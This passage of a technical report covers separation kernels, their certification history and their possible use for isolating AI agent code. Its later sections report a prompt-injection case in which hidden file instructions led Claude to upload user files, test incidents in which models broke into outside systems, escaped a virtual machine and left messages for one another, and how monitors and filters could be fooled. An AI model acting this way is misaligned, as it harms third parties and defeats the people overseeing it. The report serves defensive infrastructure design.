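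When a core switches from one partition to another, the kernel flushes the core's small caches, address translations and branch predictions. Flushing alone creates a new channel, because it takes longer if the previous program modified a lot of data. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) describes a remedy in which the next partition starts only after a fixed delay, long enough for the slowest flush and for any kernel work that holds up the timer interrupt. If the delay were 0.1 ms, three switches in a 10 ms frame would use 3% of the processor's time. With a 1 ms frame, they would use 30%. Longer turns therefore reduce both the flushing overhead and the speed of any remaining channel, but they make packets wait longer.

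Muen leaves this step to the integrator, who can schedule a special subject between two others to "scrub" the hardware state.

Flushing a large cache takes too long, and does not help if another core is using it at the same time. The kernel can divide such a cache by *colouring*. The physical address of each page of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. The number of colours is

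```
colours = cache size / (associativity × page size)
```

where associativity is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given piece of data. An 8 MB cache with an associativity of 16 and 4 KB pages has 128 colours. If the kernel gives Linux 64 of them and the driver 32, neither can push the other's data out. But Linux then has only half the cache, and can use no more than half the machine's memory. A 32 KB cache with an associativity of 8 has just one colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it.

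Colouring also requires that partitions share no memory, because even read-only sharing creates a timing channel. This is a problem for Muen, whose subjects communicate through shared memory. When the filter reads Linux's outbox, it affects how quickly Linux can access the same memory afterwards. A channel that the policy permits in one direction may therefore carry a few bits back. The checking tool of Haque and colleagues would not detect this, because it accepts read-only sharing. In 2018, Rueegsegger described cache colouring as planned but not yet implemented.

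For the same reason, Ge and colleagues give each partition its own copy of the kernel. In one of their tests, with turns of 1 ms, time protection reduced the channel through the kernel to 0.6 thousandths of a bit, which may be only measurement error. A real leak of that size every millisecond would still reveal a 256-bit key in about seven minutes.

Time protection also depends on the processor. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) reports that colouring has a low overhead, but that Intel and Arm processors of the time lacked some of the mechanisms a kernel needs. *Crisis*, an article from the Australian research agency CSIRO, says that one variant of Spectre could not have worked if Intel's processors had partitioned their branch history.

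Researchers have therefore turned to RISC-V, an open processor design that they can modify. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes tests of one such core running seL4. On the unmodified core, the receiver's running time clearly varied with the sender's secret, and the kernel lacked sufficient means to prevent this. One approach closed most of the channels, but a channel through the data cache occasionally reappeared. Memory timing depended on the cache's contents, but also on a pseudo-random generator that chooses which entry to replace and on the circuits that take turns accessing memory.

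*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that nobody had yet proved a kernel free of timing channels, but that analysts can in principle treat timing-related hardware state like stored data and reuse the methods that worked for storage channels. Such a proof would still need a processor whose shared state the kernel can fully clear or divide. Without such a processor, an integrator who has to keep a short key from a hostile program should put the two on separate computers, like the boxes in Rushby's original design.

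## What happens to a certificate over time

A Common Criteria certificate describes one version of a product as the evaluators found it at one time. Afterwards the developer fixes faults, customers move to new boards, and attackers invent new methods, but the certificate is not updated automatically. The difficulty of keeping evaluations up to date was one of the US government's reasons for withdrawing the SKPP.

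### Patches

BSI identifies PikeOS 5.1.3 down to the individual files. The x86 kernel, for example, is a software package with a particular SHA-256 checksum. If SYSGO changed a single instruction, even to fix a bug, the checksum would change and the new kernel would not be the certified one.

To get its certificate, SYSGO had to show that it sends corrections to registered users automatically. Customers must then choose between running corrected code that atsec has not examined and keeping the certified version with its flaw. Installing the correction is usually the right choice for security, but the customer may then have to explain to an approving authority why the system no longer matches its paperwork.

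The developer can extend certification to a changed version. For a minor change, BSI offers *maintenance*. The developer writes an impact analysis that describes the changes, the updated evidence and the effect on security, and BSI decides whether the change is minor. Larger changes need *recertification*, in which a laboratory evaluates the new version but can reuse earlier results.

SYSGO used maintenance for the update from PikeOS 4.2.2 to 4.2.3. It had corrected mismatches between the code and the functional specification that did not affect security, made editorial changes to the security target, and improved the user guidance. SYSGO's impact analysis is dated 5 March 2019, and BSI (2019) approved the change on 18 March, so the procedure is quick enough to be practical for changes of this sort. But BSI did not reassess the kernel's resistance to attack, and it referred users to the 2018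 report for that.

### New boards and new attacks

Moving to a new board may not require any change to the kernel. The 2022 certificate covers any processor that SYSGO's manuals list for the three families, but it leaves out the code that adapts PikeOS to a board. An integrator who changes boards can therefore keep the certified kernel but has to justify the rest. For the NXP processors, SYSGO instead had that code evaluated as well, which BSI treated as a recertification based on the 2022 evaluation.

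A new attack can make an evaluation's most important result out of date even if the product hasn't changed. atsec concluded that PikeOS resisted attackers with high attack potential, given what was known about attacks at the time, and BSI confirms this only as of the date of certification. BSI advises the developer to apply for regular reassessment, for example every year, if customers rely on the result in further evaluations or need current information for their risk management. In a reassessment, the laboratory studies the same version again in light of newer attacks. The certificate's owner must tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else finds.

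Reassessment is only a recommendation. The sec-certs project, which collects certification documents in a searchable dataset, had recorded no maintenance updates for BSI's certificate for PikeOS 5.1.3 by August 2026. The certificate alone does not show whether atsec has looked at the kernel again since 2022, so an integrator should ask SYSGO.

| Event | Position of PikeOS 5.1.3 | What the developer can do |
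|---|---|---|
| Corrected documentation or another minor change | The new version is outside the certificate at first | Maintenance, without a new look at attacks |
| Security patch in the kernel | The patched kernel is outside the certificate | Maintenance if BSI accepts the change as minor, otherwise recertification |
| New board with a supported processor | The kernel is still covered, but the board-specific code is not | Recertification that includes this code |
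| New method of attack | The certificate continues, but its evidence is older than the attack | Reassessment of the same version |
| 19 September 2027 | The certificate expires | Recertification |

### Expiry

BSI limits certificates to five years so that nobody can cite one indefinitely while attacks improve. Members of the CCRA, the worldwide recognition agreement, adopted a five-year limit in 2019.

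Expiry does not show that a kernel has become insecure. PikeOS 5.1.3 will contain the same code on 20 September 2027 as it did the day before. But atsec's independent tests of that version, which date from 2021, will be six years old by then. Trains and aircraft often stay in service for decades, so an operator who buys a system shortly before its certificate expires will use it without a valid certificate for almost all of its service life.

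To prevent a gap in certification, SYSGO would need to start recertifying by about October 2026 if the process takes almost a year, as it may have for the NXP processors.

### Why the United States withdrew the SKPP

The United States let certificates expire and also withdrew the requirements themselves. The profile issued by the Information Assurance Directorate moved to the official archive on 1 September 2011, a little over four years after it was published.

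The NSA posted its notice on its page *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf). The agency wrote that supporting SKPP evaluations had revealed difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when the profile was applied to "complex commodity platforms". For the full reasoning, it referred readers to an email to the affected vendors, a set of questions and answers, and a March 2010 study, *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*.

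INTEGRITY-178B shows why ordinary workstations were a problem. Its evaluation covered one card with one processor, and the profile required descriptions and tests of every hardware interface. A workstation has a far more complicated processor, a chipset, firmware, a graphics card and many devices that can write to memory. Manufacturers replace these parts every year or two, and each replacement could require new evidence. NSA staff also had to carry out the penetration tests, so the agency's workload would have grown with every product and platform.

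Another reason NIAP gave for archiving the SKPP was that a product's conformance to it did not by itself provide enough confidence that a larger system containing the product would protect national security information. The same objection applies to any component certificate.

According to Aviation Today, the NSA said in 2011 that it would no longer support the certification of operating systems, including separation kernels, and would concentrate instead on the evidence for a whole system in its context. The agency had lost confidence in certifying the kernel by itself as a way to protect secrets. But it still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and advised developers to keep consulting the SKPP when building them.

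The Common Criteria Portal's *Archived Protection Profiles* also gives 1 September 2011 for a US basic-robustness profile for authorization servers, at EAL2+. The US scheme seems to have retired several older profiles at once, so the date may have had little to do with separation kernels, though the NSA's reasons for abandoning the separation kernel profile were specific to it.

The withdrawal came seven months after the second certificate for INTEGRITY-178B. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* dates that certificate to 31 January 2011 and shows that it covered version 4.2 on a Compact PCI card, again with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. The certificate expired on 1 November 2014. Green Hills' competitor Wind River had a separation kernel under evaluation in 2009, but according to Green Hills, INTEGRITY-178B was the only operating system ever certified under the SKPP.

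### SYSGO against Green Hills

In 2020, when US and European aviation regulators were preparing cybersecurity rules for aircraft, Aviation Today asked both companies whether the SKPP still mattered.

Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, argued that the profile's requirements and tests were much stricter than those of DO-326A, the aviation industry's standard for security in the airworthiness process. He said a product certified at EAL5 or above would therefore have a head start in meeting that standard.

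Markus Jastroch, a spokesman for SYSGO, replied that the SKPP and high EALs were not enough. He said the profile was withdrawn for two reasons. At high assurance levels, a product's security depends heavily on where it is used, which an evaluator cannot know in advance. Security also takes continuing effort after a product has met its requirements, so certificates need maintenance. He added that, to SYSGO's knowledge, nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates in the nine years since 2011, so any hardware or software vulnerability discovered in that time would remain in the certified products.

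Jaenicke conceded that this was "technically correct" about the certified version but called it irrelevant. He said that nobody had ever published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178 or its multicore successor, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, and that Green Hills had built on the certified code, working with its customers to add features and respond to new threats. For programmes that required the highest assurance, the company supplied up-to-date documents and evidence at the level of the SKPP, so that customers could have their own systems certified for high robustness.

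Jastroch's account of the withdrawal is fair but incomplete. The NSA did mention maintenance and did want to examine whole systems, but he left out cost and scalability, as well as the agency's continued support for the design. His charge about uncorrected flaws is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to every certified product. SYSGO, for example, cannot correct PikeOS 5.1.3 without creating a version that the certificate doesn't cover.

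His stronger point is that nobody outside the company was publicly checking the corrections. Green Hills' arrangement may work well for a military programme, whose evaluators can demand the new evidence and study it. This is close to the NSA's idea of judging whole systems. But a buyer without that access has only a public certificate, which covers an old version and had expired more than five years before the exchange, and the company's description of what it has done since.

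SYSGO also said that it was "continually renewing its certificates". Its record supports this up to 2023, but it has apparently obtained no certificate since. Although it dismissed high EALs in 2020, it obtained EAL5+ in 2022.

### What a clean record shows

Jaenicke counted entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. His count of zero covers only the INTEGRITY-178 products. It dates from 2020 and comes from the company, so a buyer in 2026 should search the catalogue again before repeating it. The US National Vulnerability Database has entries from 2019 for Green Hills' general-purpose INTEGRITY system, which concern a remote-login server running on version 5.0.4. These entries are not evidence of a flaw in INTEGRITY-178, but they show why a buyer has to check which product a claim covers and which services run on top of the kernel.

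Even a correct count of zero says little unless people have been looking. Suppose a kernel has *n* flaws, and each has an independent chance *q* that somebody finds and publishes it within ten years. The chance of a clean record is then

```
P(no reports) = (1 − q)^n
```

If few researchers can obtain the kernel, *q* might be 2%, and a kernel with ten flaws would still have a clean record 82% of the time. If many researchers studied it, *q* might be 20%, and the same kernel would have a clean record only 11% of the time. These values of *q* are invented, but they show that a clean record is stronger evidence when *q* is higher. For INTEGRITY-178, *q* is probably low, because the source code is closed, the kernel runs mainly in aircraft and military equipment, and a customer who found a flaw in a weapon system would have good reasons to report it privately.

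Ranking kernels by their published flaws would penalise Muen and seL4 for being open. Muen's developers described its Spectre vulnerability, and seL4's release notes list the defect that let programs crash the kernel.

### Studies of certified products

The most ambitious attempt to compare certification with vulnerability records on a larger scale is sec-certs, a tool from researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. It downloads certificates, evaluation reports and security targets, extracts details such as assurance components, and tries to match each product to a standard product name in the National Vulnerability Database. With a match, it can find the CVEs recorded for that product.

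In a 2024 analysis, Adam Janovsky and his colleagues used this method to look for security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. They found some and presented them as a sign of which parts of certification correlate with better security. These correlations cannot establish that the requirements caused the difference. Products at high assurance levels are often smaller and harder for outsiders to obtain, and either fact would reduce the number of reported vulnerabilities regardless of how good the evaluation was.

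The PikeOS 5.1.3 entry has no linked CVEs, but the software could not have found any because it failed to match the kernel to a product name in the vulnerability database. It also mistook "PSP", SYSGO's abbreviation for a platform support package, for a security processor made by AMD. It recorded the interface specification as ADV_FSP.4 and the depth of testing as ATE_DPT.1, whereas BSI's report lists the stricter ADV_FSP.5 and ATE_DPT.3. A study that used these values would group PikeOS with products that have weaker evidence.

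The project warns users that nobody has reviewed the automatic links and that they can be wrong in either direction. A single wrong entry may matter little across thousands of ordinary products, but so few separation kernels have certificates that one error could change the result.

Individual cases give firmer evidence that certified products can contain serious flaws. In 2017, researchers disclosed the ROCA vulnerability in a cryptographic library by the chip maker Infineon. The library generated keys with a hidden structure that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. The flaw defeated the product's main purpose and had been present since at least 2012, yet chips with it had passed evaluations at EAL5+. No similar case is known for the three kernels.

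### Attempts to replace the profile

European projects tried twice to write a new profile for separation kernels. The first attempt came from EURO-MILS, the research project that also produced formal models of PikeOS. *EURO MILS Protection Profile V2.03* (Furgel and Saftig, 2016), dated 31 March 2016, sets the minimum assurance level at EAL5 with additions. Its registration number field contains only the words "registration ID", which suggests that no certification body had registered it.

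The second attempt came from certMILS, a later EU-funded project. Its members wanted to avoid producing another profile that nobody used, so they first looked for supporters. In 2018 they published a short base profile with three optional modules for different ways of dividing processor time. They also set up a working group in the Common Criteria Users Forum, where developers, laboratories and certification bodies meet.

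Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues describe in *Report on PP interoperability* how the project sought feedback on its draft. In October 2018, they presented the draft to about forty people at a workshop in Amsterdam and handed out paper questionnaires. Nobody filled one in, because people wanted to read the draft first. The team then sent an online version of the questionnaire to mailing lists, about forty industry contacts and European certification bodies. Twelve people had answered by early December, including four developers of separation kernels.

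Most respondents agreed that the field needed a profile, but they disagreed about how demanding it should be. Eight named the assurance levels they wanted, ranging from EAL3 to EAL7. One suggested dropping EALs and grading products only by their resistance to attack, while another thought government customers would need a high EAL. Others asked whether the profile covered attacks such as Spectre, and how it dealt with processor modes more privileged than the kernel's own. One respondent advised the project to consult Green Hills.

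The survey had only twelve volunteers, so it cannot represent the whole market, and some of them probably had products that they hoped the profile would suit. Still, the spread of answers helps explain why it was hard to agree on a successor. A profile that starts at EAL5, as the EURO-MILS one did, would have excluded PikeOS in 2018, when its certificate was at EAL3+, while a profile that starts at EAL3 would give a military buyer little information.

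No government appears to have adopted either profile. SYSGO and atsec staff contributed to the certMILS survey report, so they knew the draft well. Yet when BSI certified PikeOS 4.2.4 in 2022, the entry for protection profile conformance was "None", as it was for both later certificates. Other developers had little reason to use the profile if the company most closely involved did not.

### Certification in the United States now

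NIAP now accepts a product only if its security target conforms exactly to a profile that NIAP has approved. The developer cannot claim a higher EAL or add stricter requirements. On the certificate list of atsec, which works in several countries, PikeOS is marked "EAL5", while NIAP's certificates for Apple's iOS and iPadOS are marked only "PP", for protection profile.

The Apple entries show that the US scheme certifies operating systems, despite the position it took in 2011. Its evaluations are less deep than those under the SKPP. The laboratory follows fixed test instructions and searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, at the level AVA_VAN.1. Two laboratories should reach the same result, and the developer can have a new version evaluated fairly quickly. But the evaluators do not study the source code or look for unknown flaws.

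No current US profile replaces the SKPP. A kernel developer could try to use the profile for general-purpose operating systems or the one for virtualisation software, but neither requires the formal policy model or covert channel analysis that the SKPP did. Green Hills could not repeat its 2008 evaluation today, and a US certificate for a new separation kernel would provide much less assurance that it could resist capable attackers.

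### Certification in the European Union now

The EUCC, the EU's common scheme, has replaced member states' national Common Criteria schemes for new certificates. Existing German certificates remain valid until they expire. SYSGO would therefore have to apply under the EUCC to recertify PikeOS 5.1.3 in 2027.

That could be difficult at the same level. The EU's implementing regulation of 2024 restricts AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 mainly to products in a recognised technical domain, such as smartcards, and products covered by a certified protection profile that includes one of these components and appears on an official EU list. Any other product needs an exception, which the regulation reserves for justified cases. Separation kernels belong to neither of the two recognised domains and have no such profile. This may be why the separation kernel L4Re received its EUCC certificate with only AVA_VAN.3.

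The restriction gives European developers a new reason to finish a profile like the one from certMILS. If a profile with AVA_VAN.5 were listed, they could keep the strongest part of the PikeOS result without asking for an exception.

The EUCC also deals more directly with patches. A developer can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product, which should make it easier to correct a serious flaw without giving up the certificate. The scheme keeps the five-year limit.

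### The Cyber Resilience Act

Certification under the Common Criteria is usually voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes security requirements a condition for selling most software and connected devices in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting was set to begin earlier, on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

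The act places operating systems in class I of its "important" products, and hypervisors in the stricter class II. A manufacturer may assess its own class I product if it follows recognised European standards, but for a class II product it must involve an independent body or obtain a European certificate, such as one under the EUCC. A separation kernel can be described as either an operating system or a hypervisor, and the act classifies a product by its core function. PikeOS, which SYSGO sells as both, could plausibly fall into class II.

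The act does not apply to products developed exclusively for defence or national security, or to products certified under the EU's aviation safety rules, so it leaves out many of the systems in which separation kernels run. A kernel sold for trains or factories is more likely to be covered. Manufacturers of open-source products may assess their own products, even in class II, if they publish the technical documentation. If codelabs sold Muen commercially, it could probably do this, since the code and much of the documentation are already public.

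The act normally requires manufacturers of covered products to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for at least five years. If someone found a flaw in a certified kernel, a manufacturer that left the kernel unchanged for fear of losing its certificate would not meet that requirement.

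## Could a separation kernel run AI workloads?

SYSGO and Green Hills sell their kernels mainly for aircraft, trains and military equipment, where engineers know years in advance which programs will run. The software that AI companies would isolate is less predictable. Their models write code, which usually runs on ordinary processors under Linux. The models run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do neural network arithmetic quickly. A separation kernel could isolate the model-written code fairly well, but it can do much less for a model spread over many accelerators.

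A brief search found no project from 2025 or 2026 that runs either workload on a separation kernel, though a military programme could have an unpublished one. The best available evidence is the kernels' designs and certificates, and the record of the sandboxes (isolated environments for untrusted code) that AI companies use now.

### A design with four partitions

Suppose a model on another computer works as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands and reading the results. It sends its code to a machine with a separation kernel. The code has to download software and call an online service that requires a secret key. Nobody has reviewed the code, so the integrator treats it as hostile.

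In this invented design, a Linux guest runs the code and a filter decides which requests may leave the machine. A credential store holds the key and uses it to sign approved requests. A log keeps records on its own disk. Besides these four main partitions, a small fifth one holds the network driver, as in the earlier example. The policy permits these flows:

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
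| Linux | Filter | Requests and results |
| Filter | Linux | New code and replies |
| Filter | Credential store | Approved requests that need a signature |
| Credential store | Filter | Signatures |
| Filter | Log | Every request and the filter's decision |
| Credential store | Log | A record of every signature |
| Filter | Network driver | Approved requests, encrypted |
| Network driver | Filter | Incoming data, encrypted |

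If the hardware and the configuration are correct, the kernel guarantees that Linux cannot read the key from the store's memory, change the log, or send a packet without going through the filter. This holds even if the code takes over Linux completely. The kernel also protects the filter's scheduled time on the processor.

Keeping the key out of the Linux partition matters with any kernel. Cohen and Fogel of the security firm Pillar compared fourteen sandboxes for coding agents in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (2026). They point out that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but doesn't protect the sandbox's contents from hostile code running inside it, so any key stored there is available to that code.

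An attacker who took over the filter could send anything to the network and ask the store to sign anything, but could not copy the key. The store could also apply its own rules, such as signing only requests to one service and at most 100 an hour. The store's records reach the log through a channel the filter cannot write to, so an operator could compare them with the filter's records and notice signatures the filter had not reported.

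The fixed schedule lets the integrator establish, before the system starts, that the filter will never overwrite a record the log has not read. The filter cannot check this while running, because no information flows back to it from the log. Suppose the channel holds 1,000 records and the log empties it once in every 10 ms frame. If the filter writes no more than 1,000 records between the log's turns, no unread record is overwritten.

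Two practical difficulties remain. Many online services require the key itself instead of a signature, so either the store would have to insert the key and encrypt the request, or the designers would have to trust the filter with the key. A key is also short enough to leak through a slow timing channel, so a valuable one belongs on a separate computer.

### What the filter has to get right

Linux has to send its requests unencrypted so that the filter can read and check them. The filter then encrypts them, so it needs an encryption library as well as code for interpreting web traffic. Together, these would probably be larger than Muen's kernel.

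It also needs the right rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure in Cowork, a desktop product that lets the company's Claude model work on a user's files. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, and a proxy allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked correctly, but the proxy let the files through because Anthropic's address was on the approved list.

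A separation kernel would have made no difference, because the files left through a permitted flow. Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. In the four-partition design, the filter could similarly remove any credential that came from Linux and let only the store authorise requests. But someone would have to write this rule correctly for every service the filter can reach. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

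The company concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". The hypervisor and other widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but its own proxy had failed. This is one company's experience with the attacks it knows about, but it suggests that an integrator should spend at least as much effort on the filter as on choosing the kernel.

Fixed rules cannot recognise every harmful request. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that agents produce far too much data for people to read, so companies will have to use other models to monitor it. The guard would then be a model, probably a cheaper and less capable one, and its owner would need a reason to trust it.

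This would undermine Rushby's original plan, in which the censor was simple enough to verify. One remedy is to put the monitoring model in its own partition and allow it only to reject requests. A small filter with fixed rules would make the final decision, so the model could not override those rules by mistakenly approving a request. Green describes a similar division in Muse, Meta's personal agent, where classifiers assess an action and a deterministic component decides whether to allow it.

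Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's business customers complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The log in the four-partition design has the same limitation, because it records Linux's requests, not what happens inside Linux. The integrator could give a monitoring partition read-only access to Linux's memory, but that partition would need software to interpret the contents.

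### Thousands of short-lived sandboxes

AI companies start and discard sandboxes in large numbers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs when it looked for unintended internet access in its cybersecurity tests. A speaker quoted by Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine, said agents run in a "short-lived deploy-execute-kill loop". He recommended Kata Containers, which give each agent a small virtual machine and clear that machine's memory afterwards.

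Muen cannot create partitions while running, and building and starting a new system image for every task would be impractical. An integrator could instead prepare a fixed pool of identical Linux partitions. A controller could return each partition to its original state after a task, using the components codelabs already supplies for loading subjects and managing their restarts.

With eight such partitions and runs of one hour each, one machine would need about two years to complete 141,006 runs, and 24 machines would need about a month. The number of partitions and the run length are invented, but the example shows that a fixed pool can handle a large workload if the company has enough machines. The disadvantage is that each partition keeps its memory and processor time even when idle, whereas an ordinary cloud server can give them to another customer. Muen also leaves the second hardware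 thread of each core unused.

Tasks also differ in what they need, so one may need a package server and another no network at all. If all the partitions in the pool are identical, the filter has to receive a new set of rules for each run. The kernel's configuration stays fixed, but the most important permissions are now in the filter's rules. Somebody changes those rules many times a day, and no proof about the kernel covers them.

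Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers constantly modifying their test environments and warns that any change can affect the security assumptions. A separation kernel could keep the outer boundary constant while they work. For example, the integrator could set up one pool with network access and another without, so that no researcher could give a run in the second pool network access by mistake. Researchers would object if the fixed boundary kept them from giving a model the tools it needed.

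The schedule also adds delays. If each request and its reply wait a total of 20 ms for the filter's turns to run, a build that makes 1,000 requests one after another takes 20 seconds longer. The integrator can reduce the delay by giving the filter its own core.

### How the design fits the certificates

BSI certified PikeOS on the assumption that ordinary applications may be malicious, so the certification suits systems that run hostile code. But a Linux guest that relies on hardware virtualisation needs the hypervisor driver, and only the 2023 certificate for two small NXP processors covers that driver.

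INTEGRITY-178B fits less well, because its 2008 evaluation covered only a single PowerPC card. The evaluation also assumed that programs could be trusted not to exploit covert channels, which can't safely be assumed of code that a model has just written.

Muen isn't certified, so no certificate restricts the hardware it can run on. codelabs lists thirteen Intel machines that it uses for development, mostly laptops and small computers, but including one server, an HPE DL380 Gen10. The list is encouraging but doesn't show how Muen would perform on a current server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Muen can also give a Linux guest several cores, which matters for compiling large programs.

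A company that built the four-partition design on any of these kernels would therefore have evidence about the kernel, but no certificate for the complete machine. It would have to justify the server's firmware, the drivers and the filter.

### Models on accelerators

A separation kernel can treat a single GPU much like a network card. On Muen, the integrator could assign the GPU to one Linux guest and use the IOMMU to limit it to that guest's memory. The GPU's driver, which is far larger than the kernel, would run inside the guest, so a flaw in it would not give an attacker control of the other partitions. codelabs supports assigning devices this way, but its list of tested hardware includes no accelerator card.

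Sharing a GPU between partitions is much harder. The GPU has its own memory and scheduler, which the kernel's page tables and time slices do not control. The partitions would depend on the GPU's driver and firmware to keep them apart, so both would become part of the trusted computing base. Giving the whole GPU to one partition at a time avoids this, but something must still clear the GPU's memory between users and confirm that nobody has altered its firmware, neither of which the kernel can do by switching page tables.

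Large models need many accelerators, often in several machines. Fast links let accelerators exchange data without passing it through the main processor's IOMMU, and network cards can write directly into another machine's memory. A separation kernel controls one machine, so it cannot enforce a policy over the whole cluster. The network switches, the accelerators' firmware and the software that assigns jobs to machines would also need assurance. None of the evaluations of PikeOS and INTEGRITY-178B covered such hardware.

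A separation kernel could still help protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the model's partition can reach the outside world only through a filter that passes at most 100 kilobytes a second. That would allow roughly 16,000 English words a second, but copying the weights would take 116 days. The filter only has to count bytes, so it would be much easier to verify than one that has to classify requests by meaning. The direct links between accelerators would need similar limits, or the weights could be copied out through them.

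Some GPUs also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data and model from the machine's operator. Containing a hostile program is the opposite problem, because the host must be protected from the guest. A company that rents GPUs could want both kinds of protection.

### Comparison with today's sandboxes

AI companies already have several ways to isolate code on ordinary processors. A container is a group of programs that sees its own files and processes but shares the host's Linux kernel with everything else on the machine. To show why sharing a kernel is risky, Red Hat (2026) cites a Linux flaw from that year that let an unprivileged program corrupt memory shared across the machine. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host, and this second kernel handles most of the container's requests itself. Anthropic uses gVisor for the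 code that Claude runs in its chat service. Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a virtual machine with very few simulated devices.

| Isolation | Software that has to stop hostile code | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's Linux kernel | Long public use, with many published flaws | Little beyond starting the container |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's Linux kernel | Anthropic reports that it has been dependable | Extra work for each request to the kernel |
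| Firecracker | A small virtual machine monitor and the host's Linux kernel | A capable model failed to escape it in one test | Starting a guest kernel |
| Separation kernel | A kernel of under 10,000 lines, plus the supporting programs and tables | The proofs and evaluations described earlier | Fixed memory and processor time; limited hardware |

The clearest advantage of a separation kernel is its small amount of trusted code. The Linux source has tens of millions of lines. Most are drivers that any given machine never uses, but the rest is still far larger than Muen's 3,000 lines. Muen also depends on its much larger toolchain, but that code runs before the hostile program starts, so the program cannot attack it directly.

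Muen also moves much of the work of running Linux out of the kernel. A virtual machine needs software that imitates parts of a computer, and flaws in this software are a common way for attackers to escape the virtual machine. In Muen, a separate subject called the device manager does some of this work, and another subject monitors the guest. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the device manager would gain that subject's permissions, not the kernel's.

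Overhead is harder to compare. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) object that containers and small virtual machines already add start-up overhead and require managing system images. Their alternative confines agent code with ordinary Linux features and needs no special privileges. The codelabs project page for Muen gives no start-up time or speed for Linux guests, so a company would have to measure both with its own agents before choosing the kernel.

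Many sandboxes run on developers' laptops, where an agent needs access to files the developer is editing. A fixed schedule and a separate system image would be very inconvenient there. A separation kernel makes more sense for dangerous tests on dedicated machines.

### The incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, three AI companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each company described a different combination of failures:

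- According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the configuration failed, because a misunderstanding with the testing firm Irregular had left internet access switched on.
- In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, the main failure was in permitted network access, through flaws in a package service that the sandboxes were allowed to use, although the isolation software around the containers also failed.
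- At Meta, the configuration failed when Irregular inadvertently allowed a model to reach the internet, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from the software flaw at OpenAI. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found that in most of the incidents it reviewed, agents had used network access that people had given them, deliberately or by mistake.

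A stronger kernel would have enforced the mistaken configurations at Anthropic and Meta, but a fixed policy would have made the mistakes easier to find, because a simple tool could have listed every path from the Linux partition to a network card before the tests began. Anthropic lists careful checking of all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

Such a check would also be more reliable than reading a sample of the results, because only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to an intrusion. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. However, the check works only if the people running it know the list should be empty. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access, so it would have had to ask Irregular for the list and read it.

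The agents at OpenAI reached the package service through a permitted connection, so a proof that the kernel allowed only that connection would have remained true throughout the incident. Agents in separate sandboxes also left messages for one another in the service, although OpenAI had intended many of them to work alone. In the four-partition design, two Linux guests could do the same through any outside service that both could write to.

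The integrator could avoid this by removing the service. Before each run, a trusted program could copy the approved packages to a disk that the Linux guest can read but not change. The guest would then have no package server to attack and nowhere to leave messages. The run would fail if the task needed a missing package, and researchers would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

A stronger kernel could have addressed one part of the OpenAI incident, the failed container boundary. But OpenAI reports that its network controls still blocked an agent that had got past this boundary, until the agent went through the package service. Better host isolation would therefore have removed one step but left open the path to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that the agents broke into. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network control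 around them.

An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough to contain an AI model. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped three times from a standard Linux virtual machine, but could only crash the host when run in Firecracker. This was one person's test on one computer, and the model might have escaped Firecracker with more time. Still, the result is the best reason to consider a separation kernel for the most dangerous tests, because the model would have no host Linux kernel to attack. Repeating the experiment on Muen would cost little, since the kernel is free and runs on an old ThinkPad.

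## Could the certification regime be a model for AI infrastructure?

An AI company could copy the way governments evaluated separation kernels without running a separation kernel itself. The SKPP certification regime had seven main parts, each with a possible counterpart for AI execution infrastructure, meaning the hardware, system software and network controls underneath AI models and the code they write.

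There seems to be no detailed proposal for using the Common Criteria as a model for AI infrastructure. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, lists cloud services, continuously updated products and AI-enabled systems among the open problems. An AI company's infrastructure usually combines all three.

### The parts and their counterparts

| Part of the regime | Counterpart for AI infrastructure | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
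|---|---|---|---|
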